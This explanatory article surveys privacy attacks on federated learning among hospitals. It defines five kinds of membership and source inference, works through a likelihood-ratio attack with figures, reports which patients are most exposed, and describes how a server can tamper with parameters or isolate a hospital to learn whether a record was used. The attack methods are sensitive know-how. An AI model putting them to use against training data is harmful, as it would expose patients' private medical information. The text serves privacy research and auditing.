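# Record-level and source-level membership inference in federated learning, and the privacy harms of each

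## How hospitals train a disease predictor without pooling records

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result, called an update, to a server. The server combines the updates into one shared model and sends it back for more training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, which hold photos and typed messages that are too private to collect in one place. Hospitals have a similar problem because privacy law and contracts often stop them from sending patient records elsewhere, and one hospital may hold too few cases of a disease to train a reliable model.

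Each hospital keeps its own records, but the updates it sends and the finished model contain some information about them. An attacker may be able to use this information to infer that a particular record was in the training data (record-level membership inference). The attacker may also be able to infer which hospital held the record, or that a given hospital took part at all (source-level inference). How much an attacker can infer depends on what the hospitals send and who receives it.

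### Federations of hospitals and federations of phones

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them, and nearly all are always available. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, possibly billions, and any of them may drop out when its battery runs low. A server that works with hospitals can address each one by name and receives updates from it over many rounds. This matters for privacy because the server's operator can compare many updates from the same source, whereas a phone will probably contribute to a given model only once.

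Data can also be split in two ways. In horizontal federated learning, the clients hold the same kinds of information about different people, as when several hospitals record the same laboratory values for their own patients. In vertical federated learning, they hold different information about the same people. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital and a health insurer. This distinction is separate from the one between organisations and phones, and a group of hospitals can be either horizontal or vertical. *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two distinctions, using "cross-device" as another name for horizontal and "cross-silo" as another name for vertical. Its attacks are restricted to horizontal, "cross-device" learning, but that still includes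 hospitals, and its main example is a group of hospitals that train a COVID-19 model.

Some groups of hospitals do train models this way, but they are less common than the research literature can suggest. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, reviewed 22 studies and found that nine used data from real, separate sites, while eight relied mainly on simulation, splitting one dataset and treating each piece as a hospital. In one of the studies with real sites, *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) trained a model on heart CT scans from eight hospitals to help plan valve replacements. Another used registry data from 16 Dutch hospitals to predict which patients would die within 30 days of a valve replacement. Its federated model reached an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.65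 for models trained at single hospitals and 0.68 for a model trained on the pooled records. (The AUC is the chance that the model scores a patient who has the outcome above one who does not; guessing gives 0.5.)

The same pattern holds more widely. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 160 articles in which decentralised models beat single-site models in 83% of comparisons on accuracy. Centrally trained models did better still on such measures, but where both were good enough for clinical use, the median gap was only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. So for most hospitals, the realistic alternative to federation is a weaker model trained on their own records.

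### One training round among ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals want a model that predicts, from an emergency visit, whether the patient will develop heart failure within a year. Each record covers one visit and contains the patient's age, blood pressure, laboratory values and eventual outcome. A patient who visited three times has three records. Together, the hospitals hold 100,000 records, with 30,000 at the largest and 1,000 at the smallest, and they all fill in the same fields.

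The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a score for how wrong a prediction is. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, so the loss is low when that probability is high. For a patient who developed heart failure, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave that outcome a probability of 90%, 0.5 if it gave 60%, and 2.3 if it gave 10%.

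A round of training, in the template that Avent and colleagues set out, has five steps:

1. The server selects the clients for the round. With phones it takes a sample; with ten hospitals it can take all ten.
2. It sends them the current shared model.
3. Each hospital trains that model on its own records.
4. The hospitals send their updates back, and the server averages them.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

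The average is usually weighted by number of records. If hospital k holds nₖ of the n records, its update gets weight nₖ/n. McMahan and colleagues derive this weighting from the goal of a low average loss over all the records. That average loss is the sum of the hospitals' average losses, each multiplied by nₖ/n.

Suppose one parameter controls how much a certain blood value raises the predicted risk, and it starts a round at 0.50. The largest hospital trains and returns 0.60. The smallest has recently treated some unusual patients and returns 1.40. The other eight return 0.50. The new shared value is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 1.40 + 0.69 × 0.50, or about 0.54. The small hospital's jump has almost vanished from the shared model, but it is obvious in the update the hospital sent to the server.

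Step 2 is a large part of why averaging the parameters works. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to recognise handwritten digits, each model on its own 600 images. Averaging the two models gave a bad model when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone.

### Gradients, parameters or predictions

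What a hospital sends in step 4 depends on the method. Three methods cover the main possibilities.

In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) the hospital sends a gradient. This is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the direction and the rate at which the hospital's average loss would change if that parameter went up a little. The hospital calculates it at the current shared model and does no further training. The server then moves every parameter a small step against the weighted average of the gradients:

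w ← w − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · gₖ

Here w is the parameters, gₖ is hospital k's gradient and η is the step size. The method is simple but needs many rounds, because each round updates the parameters only once.

In FedAvg (federated averaging), each hospital takes many training steps before sending its updated parameters. It splits its records into small batches, takes one step per batch, and goes through the whole set several times. With batches of 50 and five passes, the hospital with 1,000 records takes 100 steps per round and the one with 30,000 takes 3,000. McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with FedSGD-style training. Most of the cardiovascular studies that Li and colleagues reviewed used FedAvg or built on it.

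FedMD (federated model distillation) does without a common model. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, designed it for participants who each want their own kind of model and may not wish to reveal its details, with medical institutions as one of the examples. It needs a public dataset that everyone can read. Each hospital first trains its model on the public data and then on its private records. After that, in every round:

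- each hospital runs its model on the public examples and sends the server the scores it produces;
- the server averages the scores into a consensus and sends that out;
- each hospital trains its model to match the consensus on the public examples, and then trains for a few more passes on its own records.

Li and Wang ran tests with ten participants, using handwriting and everyday photographs rather than medical data. They report that collaboration raised accuracy by an average of 20% over what each participant reached alone. The resulting accuracy was a few percent below what pooling the private data would have given.

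It is unclear which of the three methods reveals the least, even though no parameters leave the hospital in FedMD. Anyone who has the shared model, the step size and a hospital's gradient can compute that hospital's updated model. If a parameter starts at 0.50, the step size is 0.1 and the gradient is −2, the hospital's new value is 0.50 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.70. For FedMD, Hu and colleagues point out that the server can train an imperfect imitation of each hospital's model on the scores that the hospital sends, so the server still ends up with something like a separate model for every hospital.

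### What each attacker sees

Three kinds of attacker matter here: whoever controls the server, a fellow hospital, and an outsider who can only use the finished product.

| Attacker | FedSGD | FedAvg | FedMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Every hospital's gradient, in each round | Every hospital's parameters, in each round | Every hospital's scores on the public data, in each round |
| Another hospital | The shared model, in each round | The shared model, in each round | The averaged scores, in each round |
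| Outsider | The finished model's predictions | The finished model's predictions | Predictions of any hospital's finished model that is open to use |

The server sees far more than any other party, and it can use what it sees without breaking any rule. Avent and colleagues distinguish an honest-but-curious party, which follows the procedure and studies what it legitimately receives, from a malicious one, which also tampers with the training. An honest-but-curious server receives everything in the first row of the table unless the hospitals add a protection such as secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates, or differential privacy, which limits what any one contribution can reveal. In practice, a server may also receive other information. On the FLIP platform, which Garcia-Dias and colleagues ran between Britain and Thailand, each site also sends counts of matching patients,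 performance figures for every round and execution logs, but no individual records or images.

A fellow hospital receives only the combined result, but if it knows the weights, it can subtract its own contribution. In the example above, the largest hospital could work out that the other nine returned 0.51 on average, but not that one of them returned 1.40. With only two hospitals, the same subtraction would reveal the other's update. Hu and colleagues consider it almost impossible for a client to find out who held a record, because a client sees only the global model and knows little about who the other clients are. The second reason applies better to phones than to hospitals, because members of a medical consortium often know one another. Outsiders can also get a fair idea of who the members are from publications. For example, the author list of Tölle and colleagues includes staff of university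 hospitals in Heidelberg and Münster.

The outsider might be a doctor at a clinic that bought the model, or anyone with access to the website that offers it. The outsider enters a patient's values and gets back a probability. Sometimes the outsider also obtains the model file, for instance from a device that runs it, and can then inspect the parameters. In both cases, the outsider has access to the single model that all ten hospitals trained, but not to the separate updates that went into it.

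### Confidence, overfitting and uneven data

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top answer. If the model predicts heart failure at 95% and the patient stays healthy, both its confidence and its loss are high, with a loss of about 3.0. An attacker who sees the prediction can read off the confidence, but needs to know the patient's true outcome to calculate the loss.

Both tend to look better on records from the training data than on new ones. A model is overfitting when it does better on its training data than on new data of the same kind. If the smallest hospital trains for so long that its model gets 99% of its own 1,000 visits right but only 80% of next month's, the model has learned peculiarities of particular patients along with the general signs of heart failure. Small datasets and many passes make this more likely. In the digit experiment, McMahan and colleagues'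 models began to overfit after roughly 20 passes over 600 images. In FedAvg, every hospital makes repeated passes over its own records, so a local model can overfit in the middle of a round, before averaging removes some of the effect.

Good practice reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on each of several medical datasets, each model on a random half of the patients and with settings chosen to do well on new data. For every patient, they compared the roughly 100 models trained on that patient's records with the roughly 100 that were not. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal. On emergency-department records, random forests, a common type of model, gave detectably different predictions for 93.5% of the training records depending on whether the patient had been included. For logistic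 regression, a much simpler model, the figure was 0.8%. These models were trained centrally rather than through federated learning, but a hospital's local training is the same kind of process.

Training on a patient's records can even affect the model's predictions at their later visits. Knolle and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has three normal electrocardiograms in the training data and later returns with a heart attack. A model trained on those electrocardiograms gives the heart attack a lower probability than an otherwise similar model that was not.

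Data is uneven, or non-IID in the technical literature, when clients hold different kinds of records. One of the ten hospitals may be a heart centre where 40% of emergency patients develop heart failure, and another a children's hospital where almost none do. Laboratories also use different equipment, and doctors write up the same complaint in different ways. Li and colleagues name hardware, clinical pathways, patient demographics and documentation as sources of such differences. Hospitals also differ in size, which is separate from non-IID data but often accompanies it.

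When hospitals' data differ, their local models diverge. Training at the heart centre shifts the parameters towards predicting heart failure often, and training at the children's hospital shifts them the other way. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies these conflicting directions as one of the main reasons federated training becomes slow or unstable. The shared model can end up worse than a local one. In a study of emergency triage at two Korean hospitals, included in the review by Li and colleagues, local training reached an AUC of 0.910 and federated training 0.896.

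Researchers who simulate hospitals usually control how unevenly cases are split among them with a single number, alpha. For each diagnosis, they randomly draw each hospital's share of the cases, and a lower alpha tends to make the shares more uneven. With ten hospitals and an alpha of 100, each gets close to a tenth of the heart-failure cases. At 0.1, one or two hospitals usually get nearly all of them, and their updates will differ considerably from the others'.

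## Five questions about membership and how they differ

An attacker who studies the ten hospitals' heart-failure model might want to learn several different things about its training data, and researchers often use one name for more than one of them. The hospitals' datasets are D₁, D₂, ..., D_K, where K is the number of hospitals (10 in this example). D₃, for instance, is the third hospital's set of emergency visits. The union of these sets is D, which has 100,000 records. A single record, z, might be one visit by a 71-year-old woman, with her blood pressure, her laboratory values and the fact that she developed heart failure within the year.

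### Five definitions

In **record-level membership inference**, the attacker tries to determine whether z is in D. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) gives a typical version. The attacker can query the finished model and knows how many clients there were and how they trained it, but doesn't know which client held z or how the records were divided among them. The attacker has the complete record, including the outcome, and must answer yes or no.

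*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) defines record-level membership inference as a game, in the style of cryptography. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records and flips a fair coin. On heads, the attacker receives a record from the training data; on tails, a fresh record from the same population. The attacker examines the model and guesses how the coin fell. A blind guess is right half the time, so any success above that rate comes from the model.

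**Named-client membership inference** is the task of deciding whether z is in Dₖ, for a hospital k that the attacker chose beforehand. The attacker has z and usually the updates that hospital k sent, and again answers yes or no. Chance accuracy is one half if half the test records come from Dₖ. If z is not in Dₖ, it may be at another hospital or nowhere in the federation. The definition doesn't fix the proportions of these two kinds of non-member, and one kind may be harder to recognise than the other.

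**Source inference** takes it as given that z is in D and asks which hospital held it. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, introduced the problem. They describe the source as a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the hospital that held the record and a 0 for every other. With six hospitals and a record from the second, the list is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). For each hospital k, the attacker estimates

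P(sₖ = 1 | θₖ, z)

where sₖ is the k-th number in the list and θₖ is hospital k's local model. This is the probability that the record came from hospital k, given that hospital's model and the record itself. The attacker then names the most probable hospital. Before anyone looks at a model, each hospital has probability 1/K, so chance is 10% with ten hospitals.

**Participation inference** means working out whether hospital k contributed to training at all. The attacker has no particular record, only some knowledge of the hospital, such as what its patients are typically like. The answer is yes or no, and a random guess is right half the time if half the hospitals in the test took part. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) studies an easily confused problem in vehicle networks, where the server tries to work out which client sent an update. The server already knows who is taking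 part, and it attributes an update rather than a record.

**Patient-level membership inference** is the task of determining whether D contains any data from a person S. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is usually what a real attacker wants to know, and that the attacker will rarely have the exact training record. The attacker in the paper has other samples from S, such as a patient's visits from other years, and knows whether a few other people's data were in the training set. The attacker must determine whether the training data come from a certain group of people or from that group plus S. Random guessing is again correct half the time. The answer is the same whether one hospital has S's data or all ten do.

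### What one answer implies about another

If z is in D₃, then z is in D and hospital 3 took part, so a positive answer about a named client also answers two of the other questions. Concluding that z is in D₃ requires knowing both that z is in D and that its source is hospital 3.

Knowing that hospital 3 took part is not enough to determine whether a particular record from it is in D, because the hospital may leave out patients who don't meet the study's criteria or set some records aside for testing. But if hospital 3 did not take part, D contains none of its records.

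A record's membership also implies its patient's membership, but a patient can be a member without every one of their records being in the training data. If the 71-year-old woman's visit z is in D, then some of her data are in D. But if her hospital trained on her visit in March and not on z, from June, the patient-level answer is yes and the record-level answer is no.

In practice attackers have probabilities rather than certainties, and these multiply:

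P(z in Dₖ) = P(z in D) × P(z in Dₖ, given that z is in D)

Suppose an attacker is 80% sure that the hospitals trained on z and, if they did, 60% sure that z came from hospital 3. The probability that z is in D₃ is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The combined claim is slightly more likely to be false than true, even though each inference is probably correct on its own.

Published work on source inference sets the first of these factors to 1. In their 2023 paper, Hu and colleagues give the attacker a record that an earlier membership attack has already identified as a training record. In *FinP* (2025), the server likewise first tests whether the record was in the global training set, and looks for the client only if the result is positive. This assumption matters because the attack names a hospital for every record it receives, even one that no hospital ever held. In that case, it names the hospital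 whose model happens to fit the record best. Success rates for source inference count only training records, so they leave out this error.

The attacker may also know that z is in D without an attack, for example because the patient said so. Source inference could then succeed against a model on which record-level membership inference fails, so a protection that hides membership does not necessarily hide the source.

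One fact about membership can imply another with certainty, but converting one attack into another can add errors. An attacker with a test for named clients can turn it into a record-level test by running it on all ten hospitals and answering yes if any result is positive. If each test wrongly flags 1% of the records that its hospital never held, the combined test may wrongly flag up to 10% of the records that no hospital held.

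### What counts as chance

Experimenters use a fair coin in the membership game for convenience. If the ten hospitals' records made up a tenth of all emergency visits in the region, an attacker who always answered "no" about a random visit would be right 90% of the time.

The 1/K baseline has a similar weakness. The largest hospital in the example holds 30,000 of the 100,000 records, so an attacker who always guesses that hospital will be right for 30% of records drawn at random from D. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2021 experiments by taking 100 target records from each client, which makes 1/K the correct baseline. Outside an experiment, an attacker may do better than 1/K without using the model, for instance if they know which town the patient lives in.

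Salem and colleagues recommend a measure that takes the baseline into account, which they call advantage:

advantage = (success − G) / (1 − G)

G is the success rate of an attacker who uses only prior knowledge. An advantage of 0 means the attacker learned nothing from the model, and 1 means the attack always succeeds. In their 2023 paper, Hu and colleagues report a source inference success rate of 67.1% with ten clients. With G at 10%, the advantage is 0.63. A record-level attack that was right 67.1% of the time in the coin-flip game, where G is 50%, would have an advantage of 0.34.

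Advantage corrects for guessing, but it doesn't make the questions interchangeable, because the attackers start with different information and learn different things. Salem and colleagues point out that testing randomly drawn records measures the average risk, which can be much lower than the risk for unusual records.

### A federation of two hospitals

Suppose only two hospitals train the model, as in the Korean triage study mentioned earlier. Hospital A searches its own files for a record and doesn't find it. If A also knows that the record is in D, it can conclude that the record came from hospital B without seeing B's updates or running a source inference attack.

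This is an exception to Hu and colleagues' view that a client can hardly ever find a record's source. With two hospitals, A can do so using only the shared model. If A correctly infers that a record was used in training, and the record is not its own, then it came from the other hospital. Hiding which hospital sent which update would not help, because A never uses that information.

Success rates are also meaningless here, because only one answer is possible and A gets it right 100% of the time by elimination. The server has no patient files to search, so it still starts with a one-half chance of being right.

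In a federation of K hospitals, one that recognises a record as not its own can guess the source from the other K − 1. Its chance of guessing correctly is one half with three hospitals and one ninth, or 11%, with ten, barely better than the server's 10%. Hospitals that pool what they know can rule out more candidates, and if nine of the ten did so, they would be in the same position as hospital A.

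At the other extreme, when all the training data come from one hospital, finding that a record is in the data also reveals where it came from. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a successful membership inference on a model trained on health records can reveal the institution or location of a patient's care.

### Duplicate records and public member lists

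Suppose an ambulance moves a patient from hospital 3 to hospital 7, and both file an identical record of the visit. Four of the questions still have clear answers: the record is in D, it is in both D₃ and D₇, both hospitals took part, and some of the patient's data are in D. But source inference is meant to identify one hospital, and here two are correct. Hu and colleagues represent the source as a list of zeros and a single 1, which can mark only one of them.

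One fix is to ask for the full set of hospitals that held the record. With ten hospitals there are 1,023 possible sets, so a uniform random guess would almost never be right. Another fix, when two hospitals held the record, is to accept either hospital as correct, which raises the chance of a correct random guess from 10% to 20%. The published attacks mostly avoid the problem through their assumptions. Hu and colleagues assume one source per record and leave vertical learning, where a record can have several, to future work. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no two clients share a record.

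This assumption can fail for hospitals, because two hospitals can give the same person different IDs. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes horizontal learning as a setting in which the parties' samples have unique identifiers. It gives hospitals with different patient IDs as an example, but those hospitals could still have patients in common.

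Conversely, two people can have identical records, especially when the records contain only a few fields. Salem and colleagues describe an extreme case in which half the population's records are the same. If the experimenters take non-members only from records absent from the training data, the common record will almost always be a member. An attacker can then answer "yes" whenever that record comes up and "no" otherwise, and be right about 75% of the time without looking at the model.

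If a consortium publishes its member list and every member helped to train the model, a participation inference attack that identifies a listed hospital reveals nothing new, however high its success rate. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes a parallel for individuals. If a dataset covers a whole population, as a census does, everyone's membership is already known.

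The list leaves the questions about individual records open, though it gives a source inference attacker the names to choose from. However, if a hospital also announces that it trained on every emergency visit in 2024, anyone who knows that a patient made an emergency visit there that year knows, without an attack, that the record is in Dₖ.

### One name for different questions

Researchers use "membership inference" for both the record-level and the named-client questions. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* defines it over the union of the clients' data. Zhu and colleagues define it as deciding whether a record belongs to a target client's dataset. Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021), in *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, and *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (2022)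 also use the term for a particular client's data. Surveys differ too, with Bai and colleagues referring to membership in "the training set" and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) to membership in "a client's training dataset".

So results with the same label can't be compared directly, even when the numbers are similar. In one test on everyday photographs, Zhu and colleagues' attack found 66.98% of the target client's records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. Hu and colleagues report a similar figure for source inference, 67.1%, but it measures something different. Blind guessing would be right 10% of the time in their test, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' test it would find only 0.1% of the records at the same error rate.

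A red-teaming event that the US standards agency NIST ran in 2025 combined the record-level question with source inference. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the task, in which attackers had to assign each of 73 soybean genetic records to one of four clients or to none of them. The attackers also knew the records of one colluding client. De Carvalho Bertoli's attack assigned 53.42% of the records correctly on models without differential privacy. The paper puts random assignment at about 26%, although a uniform guess among five answers would give 20%.

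De Carvalho Bertoli calls this score consistent with earlier findings that good membership attacks level off at 53% to 60% accuracy, but these accuracies are on different scales. An accuracy of 53% is an advantage of 0.06 in a yes-or-no test with a baseline of one half, while 53.42% in the NIST task is an advantage of about 0.37, even with the higher baseline.

The terms for people and institutions are also inconsistent. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026) uses "membership inference" for the patient-level question. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), "participation" refers to individual people, not hospitals. "User-level" privacy usually protects everything a client holds, which is one person's data on a phone but thousands of people's data at a hospital. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta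 and colleagues, 2026) discusses Suri and colleagues' patient-level attacks under source inference but lists them separately in a summary table.

The table below gives the baselines for balanced tests, in which yes and no answers are equally common or every hospital supplies the same number of records.

| Inference | Question | Attacker holds | Output | Chance | A correct positive answer also settles |
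|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-level membership | Is z in D? | The record z | Yes or no | 1/2 | That some data of z's patient are in D |
| Named-client membership | Is z in Dₖ? | The record z and the name of hospital k | Yes or no | 1/2 | That z is in D and that hospital k took part |
| Source | Which hospital held z? | The record z and the knowledge that it is in D | One of K hospitals | 1/K; 1/(K − 1) for a hospital that rules itself out | That z is in Dₖ and that hospital k took part |
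| Participation | Did hospital k take part? | Knowledge of hospital k, but no particular record | Yes or no | 1/2 | Nothing about any one record |
| Patient-level membership | Are any data of S in D? | Samples of S's data, not necessarily the training records | Yes or no | 1/2 | Nothing about which record or which hospital |

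## Inferring that one record was in the training data

In the simplest membership test, the attacker concludes that a visit was in the training data if the heart-failure model's loss on it is below some threshold. This works on average, because training lowers the loss on training records, but it is a poor way to identify any particular training record. For example, the loss on a healthy 25-year-old's visit for a sprained wrist will be low whether or not the hospitals trained on it, because the model would predict "no heart failure" either way.

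Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, applied the loss test to a model that classifies small everyday photographs. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the test was right about 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The test was far better at recognising non-members, as none of the 1% of images with the highest loss were members.

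### Comparing models trained with and without the record

The likelihood-ratio test solves this problem by working out what is normal for each record. The attacker needs data similar to the hospitals' data, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of the data, half of them with the target record and half without it.
2. Note the confidence of each model, which here means the probability it gives to the record's true outcome.
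3. Fit one bell curve to the confidences of the models trained with the record, and another to those of the models trained without it.
4. Get the real model's confidence on the record, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio. If it is above a chosen threshold, the attacker answers "member".

Raw confidences don't form a bell curve, because they cluster near 0% and 100%. Carlini and colleagues therefore convert each confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out the values at both ends. For example, 88% becomes about 2, and 95% becomes about 3.

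Suppose the converted confidence for the 71-year-old woman's visit averages 3 in models trained with the visit and 2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the hospitals' model assigns her true outcome a probability of 94%, the "with" curve is about 2.7 times as high as the "without" curve, which is weak evidence of membership. At 97%, the "with" curve is about 50 times as high.

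By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no test finds more members at a given false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged) than one based on the true likelihood ratio. An attacker can only estimate this ratio, but a test based on the estimate is still much better than the loss test. Using 256 reference models, Carlini and colleagues found 8.4% of the members in the photograph dataset at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss test found almost none.

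They also tested a version that needs less compute, in which the attacker trains only models without the target record and estimates how unusual the real model's confidence would be for a non-member. The attacker can train these reference models once, before choosing any targets. At the same false-positive rate, the share of members found was at most 20% lower.

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* gives a formula for how exposed a single record is to this kind of test:

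AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Here μ and σ² are the means and variances of the converted confidences with and without the record, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the woman's visit, the difference between the means is 1, and the square root of 0.25 + 0.25 is about 0.71, so the AUC is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. This means a model trained with her visit has about a 92% chance of being more confident about her outcome than a model trained without it. If both standard deviations were 1 instead of 0.5, the AUC would be only 0.76, because the models' confidence would vary more for reasons unrelated to her visit.

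### A few exposed patients behind a reassuring average

Knolle, Menten and colleagues wrote both that paper and the memorisation study described earlier. They calculated this AUC for every training record in seven clinical datasets.

| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| EMBED | Screening mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
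| FairVision | Images of the back of the eye | 28,542 | 28,542 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Photographs of skin conditions | 16,523 | Unknown |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency visits | 418,007 | 201,213 |

As in the memorisation study, they trained 200 target models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients, and took precautions against overfitting. Splitting the data by patient kept each person's records together. They had first split the data by record, which led them to underestimate the risk, presumably because a model trained without one X-ray had often been trained on a very similar one from the same patient.

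A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, since a patient was in the training data if any one of their records was. This is reasonable, but it assumes the attacker holds the most revealing record. An attacker with a different X-ray of the same patient might do much worse.

In every dataset, the attack worked almost perfectly on a small number of patients and hardly at all on most others. Measured over all records together, it looked little better than guessing. For example, if 100 of 100,000 records have an AUC of 0.99 and the rest have 0.5, the average is only 0.5005. Knolle and colleagues argue that a stricter measure, how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, can also miss these patients when computed over the whole dataset. They want privacy audits to report results for individual patients.

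Larger models exposed more people. On the skin photographs, the attack did not reach an AUC of 0.95 for any image with the smallest model. It reached that level for 1 in 10,000 images with a larger model of the same type, and for 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer, a newer and bigger design. The share rose to 1 in 10 when the transformer received images of 128 by 128 pixels instead of 64 by 64. The trend was the same on the CheXpert X-rays, though the attack was less successful.

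The figure of 1 in 10 is based on counting every photograph as a separate patient, because the skin dataset has no patient identifiers. The researchers also trained the large models with settings they had chosen for the small one, and better settings might have reduced the large models' exposure. But the large models were the most accurate on the skin photographs, so a hospital would have a good reason to use them. The researchers link this to a theory that a model must memorise some rare cases to reach the best accuracy on them.

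### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues then compared the 1% of records with the highest AUC in a dataset with the whole dataset. Among the emergency visits, records from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared in this 1% 126% more often than expected. Records from Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected, and records from patients with cancer 18% more often.

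The largest difference was in mammography. Images with findings suspicious for cancer were 1,179% more common in the top 1% than in the whole dataset, so about 13% of these images were in the top 1%. The models were trained to predict breast density and never received the tumour findings as labels. Images of extremely dense breasts, which are also uncommon, were 755% more common in the top 1% than in the whole dataset.

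Group size seems to be part of the explanation. Most of the over-represented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset, so the model had fewer similar records from which to learn a general pattern. However, the correlation between group size and risk was only weak to moderate, and some comparisons showed no significant difference. The racial differences in the mammography data may also reflect differences in breast density. The top 1% is a relative measure, so a group can be over-represented there even if the attack on its records is far from perfect.

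For the ten hospitals, this suggests that patients with unusual records are most at risk. A child with heart failure at a hospital that mostly treats the elderly may be much easier to identify than the average AUC implies.

### Attacks on the finished model

These results assume that the attacker has the complete record, but Knolle and colleagues also tested attackers who had only part of it. For the emergency visits, they kept 20 of the 64 fields, including age, sex, vital signs and the main complaint, and set the others to zero. For the electrocardiograms, they kept one of the 12 leads. The attack was generally weaker, but it still had a high AUC for some patients. A relative or employer who knows roughly what happened at a visit might therefore be able to carry out the attack, at least against an unusual patient.

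The attacker also needs reference models, and training hundreds of them takes a lot of computation. To see how well a less demanding attack would work, the researchers tested RMIA, a newer likelihood-ratio attack that needs only one or two reference models. They ran it on two publicly available chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. RMIA compares the target model's confidence on a record with the reference model's, then checks whether the difference stands out against the same comparison for other records, 500 in this test. The researchers used a public model trained on a third X-ray dataset as the reference, so they did not have to train any models.

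The attack had an AUC of 0.61 on the CheXpert model and 0.65 on the MIMIC-CXR model. For each model, the members were 25,000 images from its training dataset, and the non-members were 25,000 images from the other dataset. The two datasets come from different hospitals, so some of this success may come from recognising a hospital's images rather than the individual X-rays. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge the difference but point out that a real attacker would probably face it too.

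Federated learning offers no protection against this attack, because the attacker only needs the finished model's prediction for the target record, wherever that record was stored during training. In FedSGD, for example, if every hospital computes its gradient on all its records, the weighted average of those gradients is exactly the gradient on the pooled records. The finished model is then identical to one trained centrally with the same steps, and equally vulnerable.

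The two models differ under FedAvg, and averaging may weaken the traces of individual records. Knolle and colleagues trained their target models centrally, so their figures may not apply exactly to a federated model. But FedAvg, unlike differential privacy, does not limit how much a single record can affect the result.

### What an attacker gains from seeing the updates

A server that receives each hospital's updates can use them to infer membership, as well as querying the finished model. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) gave an early demonstration of such an attack, which relies mainly on gradients. Training adjusts a model's parameters until the gradients on its training records are close to zero, so a small gradient suggests that a record is a member. The attacker trains a second neural network to tell members from non-members, using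 some records whose membership the attacker already knows.

The experiments tested the attack on federations of four participants. One dataset contained Texas hospital discharge records, with details such as diagnoses, procedures and causes of injury. Another contained everyday photographs. The table shows how often the attacker was right when half the test records were members.

| Attacker | Hospital records | Photographs (AlexNet model) |
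|---|---|---|
| Server that only observes | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Server that tampers with training | 71.7% | 92.1% |
| Participant that only observes | 62.4% | 73.1% |
| Participant that tampers with training | 66.4% | 76.3% |

The attacker tampers by changing the parameters to raise the loss on the target record. If a hospital holds the record, its next round of training will lower that loss again, while training at a hospital without the record is not particularly likely to do so. The server can also isolate a hospital by withholding the other participants' updates from it. That hospital's model then retains more information about its own records, because averaging no longer dilutes it. The server's highest figures come from combining tampering with isolation.

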